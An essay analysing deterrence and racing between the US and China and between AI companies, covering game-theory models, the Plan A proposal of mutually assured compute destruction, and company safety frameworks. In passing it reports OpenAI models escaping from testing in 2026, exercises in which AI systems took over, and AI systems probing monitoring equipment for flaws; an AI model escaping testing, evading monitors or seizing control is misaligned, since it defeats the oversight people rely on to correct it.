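In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues model the race over time. Two states gain technical knowledge at random, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. If it deploys, it chooses between a safer version and a more powerful one, which raises both its chance of winning and the risk of a disaster for both states.

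They find that the state behind doesn't always cut corners. It waits if it is so far behind that it has little chance of winning, or if it doesn't much mind the leader winning. If it is hostile and only moderately behind, it gambles, and the leader may take more risks in response. They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck may not dare to cheat if they could be caught, and those at the back have given up, but those in between can win only by taking a short cut.

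The rival in the running example is a runner-up of this kind. The gainer can ignore the rival's threat to race if the rival is hopelessly far behind or only mildly hostile. The threat is believable when the rival is capable and very hostile, but such a rival might well have cut corners anyway.

Making AI safer can also raise the total risk in this model, because a state that had been avoiding a dangerous version of the technology may decide to use it once it becomes a little less risky. Further improvements eventually bring the total risk down. In the running example, safety research that cut r from 3% to 0.5% would raise the dq needed for deterrence from 0.57 to 0.89. A gainer that the old risk had held back might now go ahead, so a race would be more likely, though much less dangerous.

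### When the fear of a race can hold both sides back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would choose to hold back. Each country decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by taking less care. One country gets AGI first and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either country accelerates, both face the same expected loss from a catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates still has a chance, x, of coming first, but x is below one half.

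Accelerating alone gains a country an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B), minus the expected harm from catastrophe. If the extra is bigger than the harm, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the harm is bigger, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This is a coordination game, and the countries can still end up racing if each expects the other to.

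In the running example, winning is worth 8 more than losing. If accelerating alone raised a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, it would be worth 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. The expected loss equals that gain at r = 2.4%. At r = 3% the expected loss is 3, so the countries can hold back, but at r = 0.5% it is 0.5, so they race.

A threat to race deters neither country in the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, because both race regardless. In the coordination game, neither wants to race alone, so they mostly need reassurance that the other won't race. The threat would be more useful if one country could watch the other and respond.

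Abraham and colleagues assume that a single country accelerating creates the whole danger. If so, a second racer adds no risk and evens the odds, so racing in return always makes sense and the gainer should expect it. But the response then only takes away the gainer's advantage, without adding the risk that gave the threat its force in the running example. They mention that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. I think this is probably the realistic case, and it would make the threat to race in return both more frightening and harder to believe.

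Countries can also revise their choice as they go, so Abraham and colleagues repeat the game until somebody develops AGI. Both countries start by holding back, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. This punishment lasts only as long as the race. Suppose a country's benefit each round is 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both accelerate and 2 if it accelerates alone, with r at 0.5%. If the chance of AGI arriving in any round is 5%, a country that cheats can expect many rounds of lower benefits, so both hold back. If the chance is 50%, the race will probably end before those losses outweigh the gain from cheating, so a country does better by accelerating. With these numbers, countries stop holding back once the chance exceeds about 28% a round.

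The example also assumes that both sides are better off in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. A government that saw faster AI as a source of growth and better weapons might think the opposite, and then permanent acceleration would hardly be a punishment.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Sytsma and Moon, adds the possibility of cheating in secret. A state that expects to suffer in any catastrophe it causes will partly deter itself. But if it cheats purely to reach AGI first, only the prospect of detection can stop it. As AGI comes to seem imminent, less time is left for punishment, and only penalties that take effect after AGI arrives might still work. Sytsma and Moon want governments to design such penalties early. But a state that had won the race might be strong enough to ignore them, which is the problem Fearon described.

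Repeating the game doesn't make cooperation easier in every model. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a one-off game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that restraint is easier to sustain when the shared danger is larger.

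### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are reasons to hold back. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. A rival that believed it was about to lose everything might then attack. If AI were powerful enough to defeat a superpower, losing control of it would threaten the winner too. And whoever controlled it at home, perhaps one company or a few officials, could overthrow the government that funded it.

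Katzke and Futerman conclude that two rational governments face a "trust dilemma", with the same structure as the Stag Hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. They therefore think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect, and that an agreement might need little enforcement beyond the fear of setting off a race.

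The low figure of 11% depends on valuing racing alone at only 2. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out how supporters of racing see the same choice. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. A government with those preferences would race however much it trusted its opponent to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture. They grant that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think that no opponent is certain to, and that a government's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

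Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government that cared only about its own survival might race. Suppose the United States thinks that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back if it were persuaded that the chance of China building was below 10%, so the outcome depends heavily on how much each side can learn about the other.

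Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. A Lawfare article argues that a truce makes more sense when the contest is closer.

### The case for a secure lead

Anthropic's paper draws almost the opposite lesson from a close contest. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with or just behind American ones, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give democracies time to set the rules. They would do this by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

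Anthropic expects the competition over whose values will shape AI to continue with no definite end. Its main fear is that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI for automated repression at home and military advantage abroad. It doubts that Chinese labs are as careful as American ones, noting that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if America has a large lead.

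Anthropic would gain commercially from these policies because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and by September its chief executive was also calling for a slowdown in AI development.

The American government's case rests more on distrust. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), President Trump claims that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. His adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown, and that the United States didn't trust China to keep its promises and couldn't check whether it did. China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly, although Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, has called for more dialogue on AI.

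### What divides them

Both camps think a close race is dangerous, so they disagree mainly about how to avoid one. *Racing to the precipice* partly supports Anthropic's position, because in its model a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. But the model's leader is careful only because it prefers a safe victory to a risky one and knows its lead is big enough. A real government might use a two-year lead to pull further ahead.

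The sources also disagree about what the country that is behind would do. Anthropic's argument works if a lead of 12 to 24 months leaves China too far behind to gain by cutting corners. If Stafford and colleagues are right, such a lead could make matters worse if China were still close enough to gamble and hostile enough to want to. Katzke and Futerman worry that China would attack instead. Nobody knows how long a lead has to be before the country behind gives up, or whether a great power ever would.

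Sacks thinks verification is impossible, while Katzke and Futerman think satellites would easily spot the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project needs. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips, as is already starting to happen.

The deepest disagreement is over how bad losing would be compared with a catastrophe. In the running example, even a government certain to win would prefer mutual restraint to racing if r were above 4%. If winning brought a decisive strategic advantage worth 54, r would have to be above 54%. Katzke and Futerman would object that the value of winning can't be separated from r, because an AI that made victory worth so much would also be more dangerous. A government that regards Chinese dominance as nearly as bad as extinction will find this less persuasive, since it would accept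 a large risk of catastrophe to prevent that dominance.

The effect of a threat to race depends on what Washington wants. If Washington insists on a lasting lead, Beijing gains little by holding back and has no reason to fear a race it believes has already begun. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI. That threat would at least leave Beijing something to gain by agreeing, if Washington were willing to slow down too.

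## Could both sides leave their computing power open to destruction in advance?

A strike on a data centre outside Washington could start a war, and a threat to race does little to deter a side that expects to win. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China agree beforehand how each could destroy the other's compute, and then place their compute where the other can reach it. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the two governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is the part of the deal meant to apply if the deal fails.

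MACD is needed because the rest of the plan forbids laboratories to let AI systems rapidly improve themselves but allows the world to keep building data centres. If the deal collapsed after several years, both sides would resume the race with far more compute than they had when they stopped. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a project one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away by 2033. He wants a collapse to return everyone roughly to where they started, which means destroying the data centres they built in between.

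### Codes and borders

The first mechanism would be built into new chips in the United States and China, which would need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. Either government could shut down the other's data centres by stopping the messages.

Under the second mechanism, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could send troops across the border to seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips rather than hand them over. The sites would deliberately be too far from their owner to defend. If they were somewhere more neutral, two armies might fight over them.

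Kokotajlo recommends using both, since an engineer might find a way around the codes but could not hack a border. The codes also have the advantage that a stopped chip can be restarted. A rival that was unsure what it had seen could withhold the codes for a day while it asked questions. If its suspicions proved wrong, it would have done much less harm than by invading. Withholding codes would also allow the small, repeated penalties that Schelling recommended for making a threat believable.

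Each country would also keep some chips out of the other's reach. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that countries' shares of this "cold storage" would match what they had before the deal. The United States would hold 80%, China 8% and everyone else 12%.

### Why the threat is easier to believe

MACD reduces the risk of war compared with a strike. Apart from that risk, the rival loses more by carrying out MACD, because it should expect to lose its own exposed compute in return. Suppose again that the rival loses 1 by attacking data centres on the gainer's own soil, plus another 500 if a full war follows. If the chance of war is 3%, its expected loss from attacking is 16, and a rival with L = 8 will not attack.

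Under MACD the rival loses its exposed compute, worth 5. If destroying a half-empty site in the Mongolian steppe carries a 0.5% chance of war, the average loss is 7.5, and the same rival would respond. The margin is narrow, because any chance of war above 0.6% would make the threat empty again. Kokotajlo admits that MACD could still lead to a world war, but he hopes it would offer a way out of one.

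He also wants the response to hurt the side that carries it out. If destroying compute did that side no harm, governments would threaten it even in tariff disputes. A government that stands to lose 1 in a trade dispute will not accept a loss of 5 to win it, but it might accept a loss of 5 to avoid losing 8 to a rival's superintelligence. The designers therefore need this loss, c, to be larger than the stakes of an ordinary dispute and smaller than the loss from a rival's superintelligence.

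### An older agreement to stay vulnerable

The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues also cite. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately left nearly all their cities undefended against missiles. The treaty allowed each country only two missile-defence sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and two years later they cut this to one site each.

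The treaty, which lasted thirty years, shows that enemies can agree to stay exposed to attack. But it required a smaller sacrifice, because missile defences of the time did not work well. The United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976, months after completing it. Under Plan A, each government would put machines that work extremely well, and that run much of its economy, where its main adversary could destroy them.

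Violations of the ABM Treaty also happened slowly. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The two sides had set up a commission to discuss such complaints, and they argued for six years before the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Nobody needed to act sooner, because one unfinished radar could not defend a country. A government that discovered a forbidden AI project might have only weeks to respond.

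Plan A should also be harder to abandon than the ABM Treaty. Either superpower could leave the treaty with six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002, and then build what it liked at home. A country that left Plan A would still have its data centres on the other side of the world. Replacing them would take years, and its rival could destroy them as soon as the work began. That should also make governments more reluctant to sign the deal.

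### The dry tinder problem

Forethought compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before. The wood, or "dry tinder", represents the compute that builds up while AI research is restrained. Forethought reads the plan's figures as implying that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as when the pause began, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040.

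Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table applies that factor to an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal. It also shows results for factors of 3.5 and 8, the ends of the project's range for the effect of a tenfold cut in compute.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Duration if the deal collapses in 2033 | Duration if it collapses in 2040 |
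|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it extends a guess about one tenfold increase to four of them, and because some experiments take time however many chips are available. It may also be impossible to build so much so quickly. If the world started with 200 million H100-equivalents, it would have 20 billion by 2033. Even if the new chips were ten times as efficient as H100s, they would draw about 2,600 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of the world's average electricity output today. The scenario relies on robots to build the power plants and factories. A slower build-up would leave less computing power to fuel rapid AI progress, but it would also produce less of the wealth that is supposed to make the deal attractive.

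Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Companies would publish their new algorithms, and the governments would ban the ones they considered too risky. Anyone who broke the deal could then start using every banned method at once. More and more countries would also have enough compute to do this, so each would have more rivals to fear and more reason to break the deal first.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up a hundredfold could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the deal might cause the event it was meant to control.

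### Would either side go through with it?

The arrangement therefore depends on destroying the compute promptly. Forethought doubts that inspectors could reliably spot a violation within days, especially if the violator had millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring equipment. It suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for these flaws, but admits that the people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for them too. A violator could also secretly disable the codes and fly in troops to hold its data centres for a few days, so Forethought would forbid each country from keeping military forces near its own sites.

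The greatest worry raised in the paper is that a rival able to destroy the compute would choose not to. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work by discouraging attacks, but under MACD it discourages a state from enforcing the deal. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep them and race.

China might gain little by enforcing the deal, because the Americans could copy their model and algorithms elsewhere before the chips were destroyed. If that let the violator keep half its advantage, a rival with L = 8 would give up 5 to avoid a loss of only 4, so it would do better to let the violation stand. A delay can therefore make MACD irrational even for a government that would have been willing to respond on the first day.

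The damage from carrying out the threat would also grow over time. Destroying data centres would achieve little if the violator could quickly replace them, so the plan puts chip factories and robots in zones that the other side can destroy too. Forethought calculates that carrying out the threat would eventually mean destroying most of the physical economy. It notes that Nvidia got export controls on its chips removed, and expects far greater pressure against MACD.

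Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and that a government might back down. He imagines a new American president who favours AI, and companies that claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries are unsure whether to believe the companies, but they are not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so they do not carry out their threat when the United States goes ahead. He argues that this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem, and the other governments would have responded if they had thought they were about to be conquered or killed.

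That answer is reasonable if governments judge the danger correctly. Kokotajlo himself thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve something dangerous. His team has run about ten exercises in which players began with a US–China deal, and on average these went much better than exercises without one. But in roughly two of them, the governments restricted compute without opening up the research and learned little about safety. A new administration then removed the restrictions, development rushed ahead, and the AI systems took over.

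As a remedy, Forethought suggests taking the choice away from people as the stock of compute grows, and having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable. But a system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have almost a 10% chance of wrecking both economies by mistake over a ten-year deal. The proposal would also give AI systems control of weapons, even though the plan is meant to keep AI systems under control.

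### Who decides, and who holds the keys

Two governments could agree to destroy each other's compute after a breach and still disagree about whether one had occurred. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI systems that keep learning while they work. Such systems could be very profitable, but they would undermine safety tests done before a model's release. Chinese regulators think the systems are fine, while American regulators want to ban them. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout, and eventually both countries ban them.

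*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this describes a contest of strength rather than an agreement. Treaties normally narrow what the parties can fight about. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a dispute procedure meant to produce different results from a simple test of power. Plan A describes in detail how the two sides could ruin each other, but barely covers how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. The paper argues that this omission is probably not an oversight, since any procedure Washington would accept might be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

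In a reply, one of the plan's authors says that the team debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and still thinks that openness and MACD together are better than neither. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the point about getting governments to sign. According to the critique, a leader deciding whether to join would weigh a vague danger from AI against the concrete fact that an adversary could now cripple their country's economy.

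The adversary might also destroy the computing power for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain from destroying everyone's. Beijing might in turn worry about what an unstable American president would do with the same power. Kokotajlo argues that the heavy losses would discourage casual use. In the example, that works as long as both sides lose about 5. If one side loses only 1, it has a weapon it can use in trade disputes with little harm to itself.

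The countries that host the data centres would gain power too. Kokotajlo was asked whether Canadians would accept a huge Chinese building programme that might one day be a target. He said the two governments could choose another host if Canada refused, and he expects many countries to volunteer. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry, and it could ask for part-ownership and to see what went on inside the data centres. He grants that hosts could then destroy the chips themselves, and expects a lot of squabbling over who gets that ability.

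A host or a neighbour might prefer to keep the chips rather than destroy them. China would hold the codes for the American data centres in Mongolia, so if its troops captured the centres intact, it could go on sending the messages and use the chips itself. To prevent this, the owner needs a quick way to destroy its own equipment, and Kokotajlo assumes the staff would do it. If raiders reached the machines before the staff did, an arrangement meant to disarm both sides could instead give one side a large amount of the other's compute.

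Placing data centres within a rival's reach works less well with more than two sides. Forethought raises the case of Europe catching up. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could not stop a European project without Chinese help, so China and Europe could race together.

### As the balance shifts

Forethought says the plan would give the United States 35% of the world's compute by 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The chips in cold storage would still be divided in the old proportions, so destroying the rest would increase the American lead over China from less than two to one to ten to one.

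This makes the threat lopsided. China would lose its data centres and years of progress in catching up, so it would be slow to punish an American violation. The United States would lose a great deal of wealth but regain its lead, and a president who regretted the deal might look for an excuse to end it. The cold stores are supposed to return both sides to a familiar balance, but the side that has gained under the deal will see that as a loss.

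Forethought worries instead that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be far better placed to win a race than it is now, since it would have more chips and would know all the published algorithms. Even after MACD, it would still know the algorithms. The AI Futures Project thinks an international slowdown has about an even chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years, so it matters a lot who would be ahead afterwards.

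Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't want a deal now, because they expect to win in the long run. They might change their minds if they concluded that they could not catch up. The United States has less reason to sign while it is ahead. The best time for a deal would be when both sides feared losing, and that period might be short.

### What hidden chips are worth after a collapse

A secret stock of chips becomes more valuable when everyone else's chips are destroyed. The scenario's hidden site has 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would be one in 40,000 of the world's 20 billion in 2033. If MACD then destroyed everything except 200 million chips in cold storage, the hidden site's share of the world's compute would rise a hundredfold, to one in 400, without the site adding any chips.

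Whether this threatens anyone depends on how much computing power is in cold storage. Forethought gives the shares but no total, so the table shows results for several totals, each divided in the proportions above. It assumes that China owns the hidden site. Neither group has published these results, which come from simple arithmetic on the two groups' figures. Without the hidden site, the American lead would be 10 to 1 in every row.

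| All cold storage (H100-equivalents) | United States | China, declared | China with its hidden site | Resulting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 160 million | 16 million | 16.5 million | US ahead, 9.7 to 1 |
| 20 million | 16 million | 1.6 million | 2.1 million | US ahead, 7.6 to 1 |
| 2 million | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 660,000 | US ahead, 2.4 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 160,000 | 16,000 | 516,000 | China ahead, 3.2 to 1 |

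The hidden site could decide who leads if the cold stores are small, but it hardly matters if they are large. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents without being detected. If China had hidden that many, it would roughly match the United States in the third row.

A hidden stock also weakens the threat before anyone carries it out. It lowers h, because the gainer would still have the hidden chips, and it raises c, because the rival expects to be in a worse position after the destruction. Even suspecting a secret site might make a rival hesitate, and that suspicion could be impossible to remove. Kokotajlo points out that because of smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are, so it could not account for them even if it wanted to.

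Large cold stores would make a few hundred thousand missing chips less important, but they would also let both sides restart the race at about the speed they had before the deal. If the aim is to slow that race, the stores should be small, and the missing chips then become important. The plan allows a return to the old speed, which suggests large stores. In that case MACD would serve only to prevent a race faster than today's, and preventing a race altogether would depend on something else.

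In the discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a defender of the plan replies that a secret project using illegal chips would struggle to stay undetected. That is probably true while inspectors are visiting chip factories and reading sales records, but after a collapse those inspections would stop, just when finding the hidden site had become important.

### Freezing the chips, or stopping altogether

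Forethought would start by freezing the hardware. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Computing power would not accumulate, and if the deal broke down, anyone who wanted more would have to spend years building it. Governments could switch to Plan A's approach later if they found that they could destroy data centres quickly and reliably, whereas switching from Plan A to a freeze would mean demolishing valuable property.

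Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. His main objection is that destroying data centres wouldn't undo the invention of new algorithms. He also thinks that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones, and that spare compute would let developers use safe but inefficient methods.

MIRI researchers went further in November 2025, publishing a draft international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of more capable general AI. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, perhaps a twentieth of what outside analysts think GPT-4 needed in 2022. It would also require owners to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring, and would restrict research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing AI systems.

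The two limits work together because sixteen H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations. A hidden site with 500,000 H100s running at the same rate would need less than an hour and a half. Such a site would fall further behind the open laboratories each year under Plan A. But those laboratories would not be advancing under a halt, so inspectors would have to find the site.

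If the halt fails, much less would be destroyed, and governments would not have to keep each other's economies under threat. But it has no bloodless way to punish a violation. The draft lets members escalate from economic penalties to sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware, and it asks them not to treat such an attack as a provocation. This again raises the possibility of strikes on a country's home soil, along with the doubts about whether one nuclear power would order such a strike against another.

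Kokotajlo objects to a shutdown because he thinks it would not last. He says he might support one if convinced that governments could keep such a deal for decades. A shutdown would at least be simple to start, since inspectors could go to the data centres today, unplug the machines and check that they were cold.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. After President Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. China's statement of 26 September called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

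Neither measure limits anyone's AI or puts any chips within the other side's reach. Kokotajlo now thinks his team should have shown the United States regulating its own companies first, because China would take an American proposal more seriously if America had already accepted some of the burden. But Trump seems opposed to such regulation. Days after the summit, the Associated Press reported, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI.

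An incident channel could still be useful, because two governments that report accidents to each other are less likely to mistake one for an attack. They might also get used to arguing about evidence, a habit that Plan A assumes but doesn't explain. The talks that led to the ABM Treaty opened in November 1969 and took two and a half years, while Washington and Beijing have until 2029 in the scenario.

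## Can AI companies deter one another in this way?

The American and Chinese governments are only starting to talk about AI, but the companies that build the most advanced systems compete with each other every day. A company has a better chance than a foreign government of learning about a competitor's hidden build-up, but it will find it harder to punish the competitor, because most ways of seriously hurting it are illegal.

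### What a company can hide, and for how long

Fortune (2026) reported that one of the OpenAI models that escaped from testing in July 2026 was an unreleased research system more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. Competitors learned about it because of an accident. In early August OpenAI was discussing the risks of its next model, Astra, which it began to release in September. For about a month competitors knew that Astra existed but couldn't test it.

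Outsiders know how much of a company's research is done by AI only if the company tells them, as Anthropic did when it published its 26% figure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI released data in November on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same data and proposed using it to pace development. But a company could hide its progress by leaving out its best model, and the scores are comparable only if all the companies test on the same text.

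Such a lead might not last long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports his view that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that hid its lead could therefore expect competitors to match it within months, unless the hidden model sped up research and the lead grew. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells.

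A safety measure can look much like a hidden build-up. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January. The delay slows Anthropic down, but the pause in releases might not, because its staff can still use an unreleased model for their own research. Competitors have to rely on the company's own account of how much its staff use it.

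### What a competitor could do about it

The table shows the main counter-moves open to a company. The legal column describes the United States in general terms.

| Counter-move | Harm to the gainer | Harm to the rival | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening its own safeguards | Tougher competition and a share of any disaster | The same risk of disaster, plus lawsuits and lost trust | Often legal, but may break state law or its own promises |
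| Releasing sooner | Lost sales | Less testing, and a model that competitors can study | Usually legal |
| Cutting off access or supply | Lost tools, chips or computing power | Lost revenue | Usually legal for one company acting alone |
| Calling in regulators | An investigation, a fine or a blocked release | New rules that also bind the rival | Legal, even for several companies together |
| Sabotage | Lost work | Damages, and prison for those responsible | A crime |

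An AI company could threaten to loosen its safeguards or release sooner, which is the commercial version of racing in return. This threat has the same weakness, because the company it is meant to deter may expect its competitors to hurry no matter what it does.

Companies have already cut off rivals' access to their models. *Wired* reported that Anthropic ended OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in August 2025, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic still allowed access for safety testing, and later that month each company published tests of the other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

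OpenAI has since tightened its own terms to bar customers from using its models' answers to train competing systems, effective 20 November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). In July, OpenAI had found more than 4,000 accounts sending 16,000 requests over two days to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

This kind of cut-off hurts a company that is behind and wants to copy a better model, but it would do little to a company that already had the best model and was keeping it secret.

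Cutting off a company's chips or cloud computing would hurt it more, but it would also hurt the supplier. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and owns part of the company, so if it cut Anthropic off, it would lose sales and reduce the value of its investment.

### What competitors may not agree to do

The railways in Porter's study could run a cartel openly because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, until 1890. Today a company acting alone may usually stop dealing with a competitor, but an agreement among several companies to punish another is legally risky, even if they have a good reason. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had boycotted shops selling copies of its members' designs. In 1978 it rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

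Even a public warning can lead to antitrust charges. In 2004 Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, used a call with investors to tell its only major competitor that it would raise its prices, but would resume their price war if the competitor went after its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis with inviting the competitor to collude, and Valassis settled. A threat about AI safety differs from a threat about prices, but a company's lawyers would probably still object to the kind of clear threat Schelling recommends.

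Competition law may also prevent companies from agreeing to hold back. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might block a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic had raised. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that laboratories worry about being investigated if they work together on safety, and that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what they permit.

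*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes four ways to organise a pause. In one, several developers hire the same auditor and all agree to stop if any of their models fails its tests. Such a contract would harm every company if one company's model was dangerous, so they would all have a reason to watch each other. However, a company far behind would lose little by failing and might welcome a pause that stopped the leader. In another version, the law requires each developer to test its models and pause if it finds dangerous capabilities, so competitors would not need an agreement with each other.

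Companies may lobby together for such a law. Critics suspect their motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. The objection is reasonable, because an agreement to slow research could easily become an agreement to keep prices up. A narrow exemption that covered only safety limits and required a government official to be present would make that less likely.

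### Safety promises that depend on competitors

The closest AI companies come to a real threat of mutual harm is a safety promise with an exception that depends on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company must have before it releases a dangerous model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

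Before using the exception, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed and announce that it is adjusting its requirements. It must judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, a condition that The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also reports. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the exception may change or disappear.

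This exception is a very weak threat. A competitor triggers it only by releasing a system, so a competitor that kept a powerful model in-house would be safe. The conditions also limit the danger that OpenAI's response could create, which is sensible for public safety but leaves the competitor with little to fear. The competitor would face a stronger OpenAI product, but it would face one sooner or later anyway, so the exception mainly gives OpenAI permission to follow a competitor's release.

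The conditions do limit how far standards can fall. If every company followed the same rule, none could loosen its safeguards first. A decline would have to start with a company that had no such rule or that misjudged a competitor.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a stronger promise, that the company would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's list of complaints about the company, which includes this change and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

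The new policy gives a competitor no reason to hold back. Anthropic keeps going if the competitor stays close behind, and may pause if the competitor falls far behind, which would let the competitor catch up. Hidden build-ups make this worse because Anthropic can't be sure that it leads. If it suspects that a competitor has a better model in-house, it has grounds not to pause even when it is ahead.

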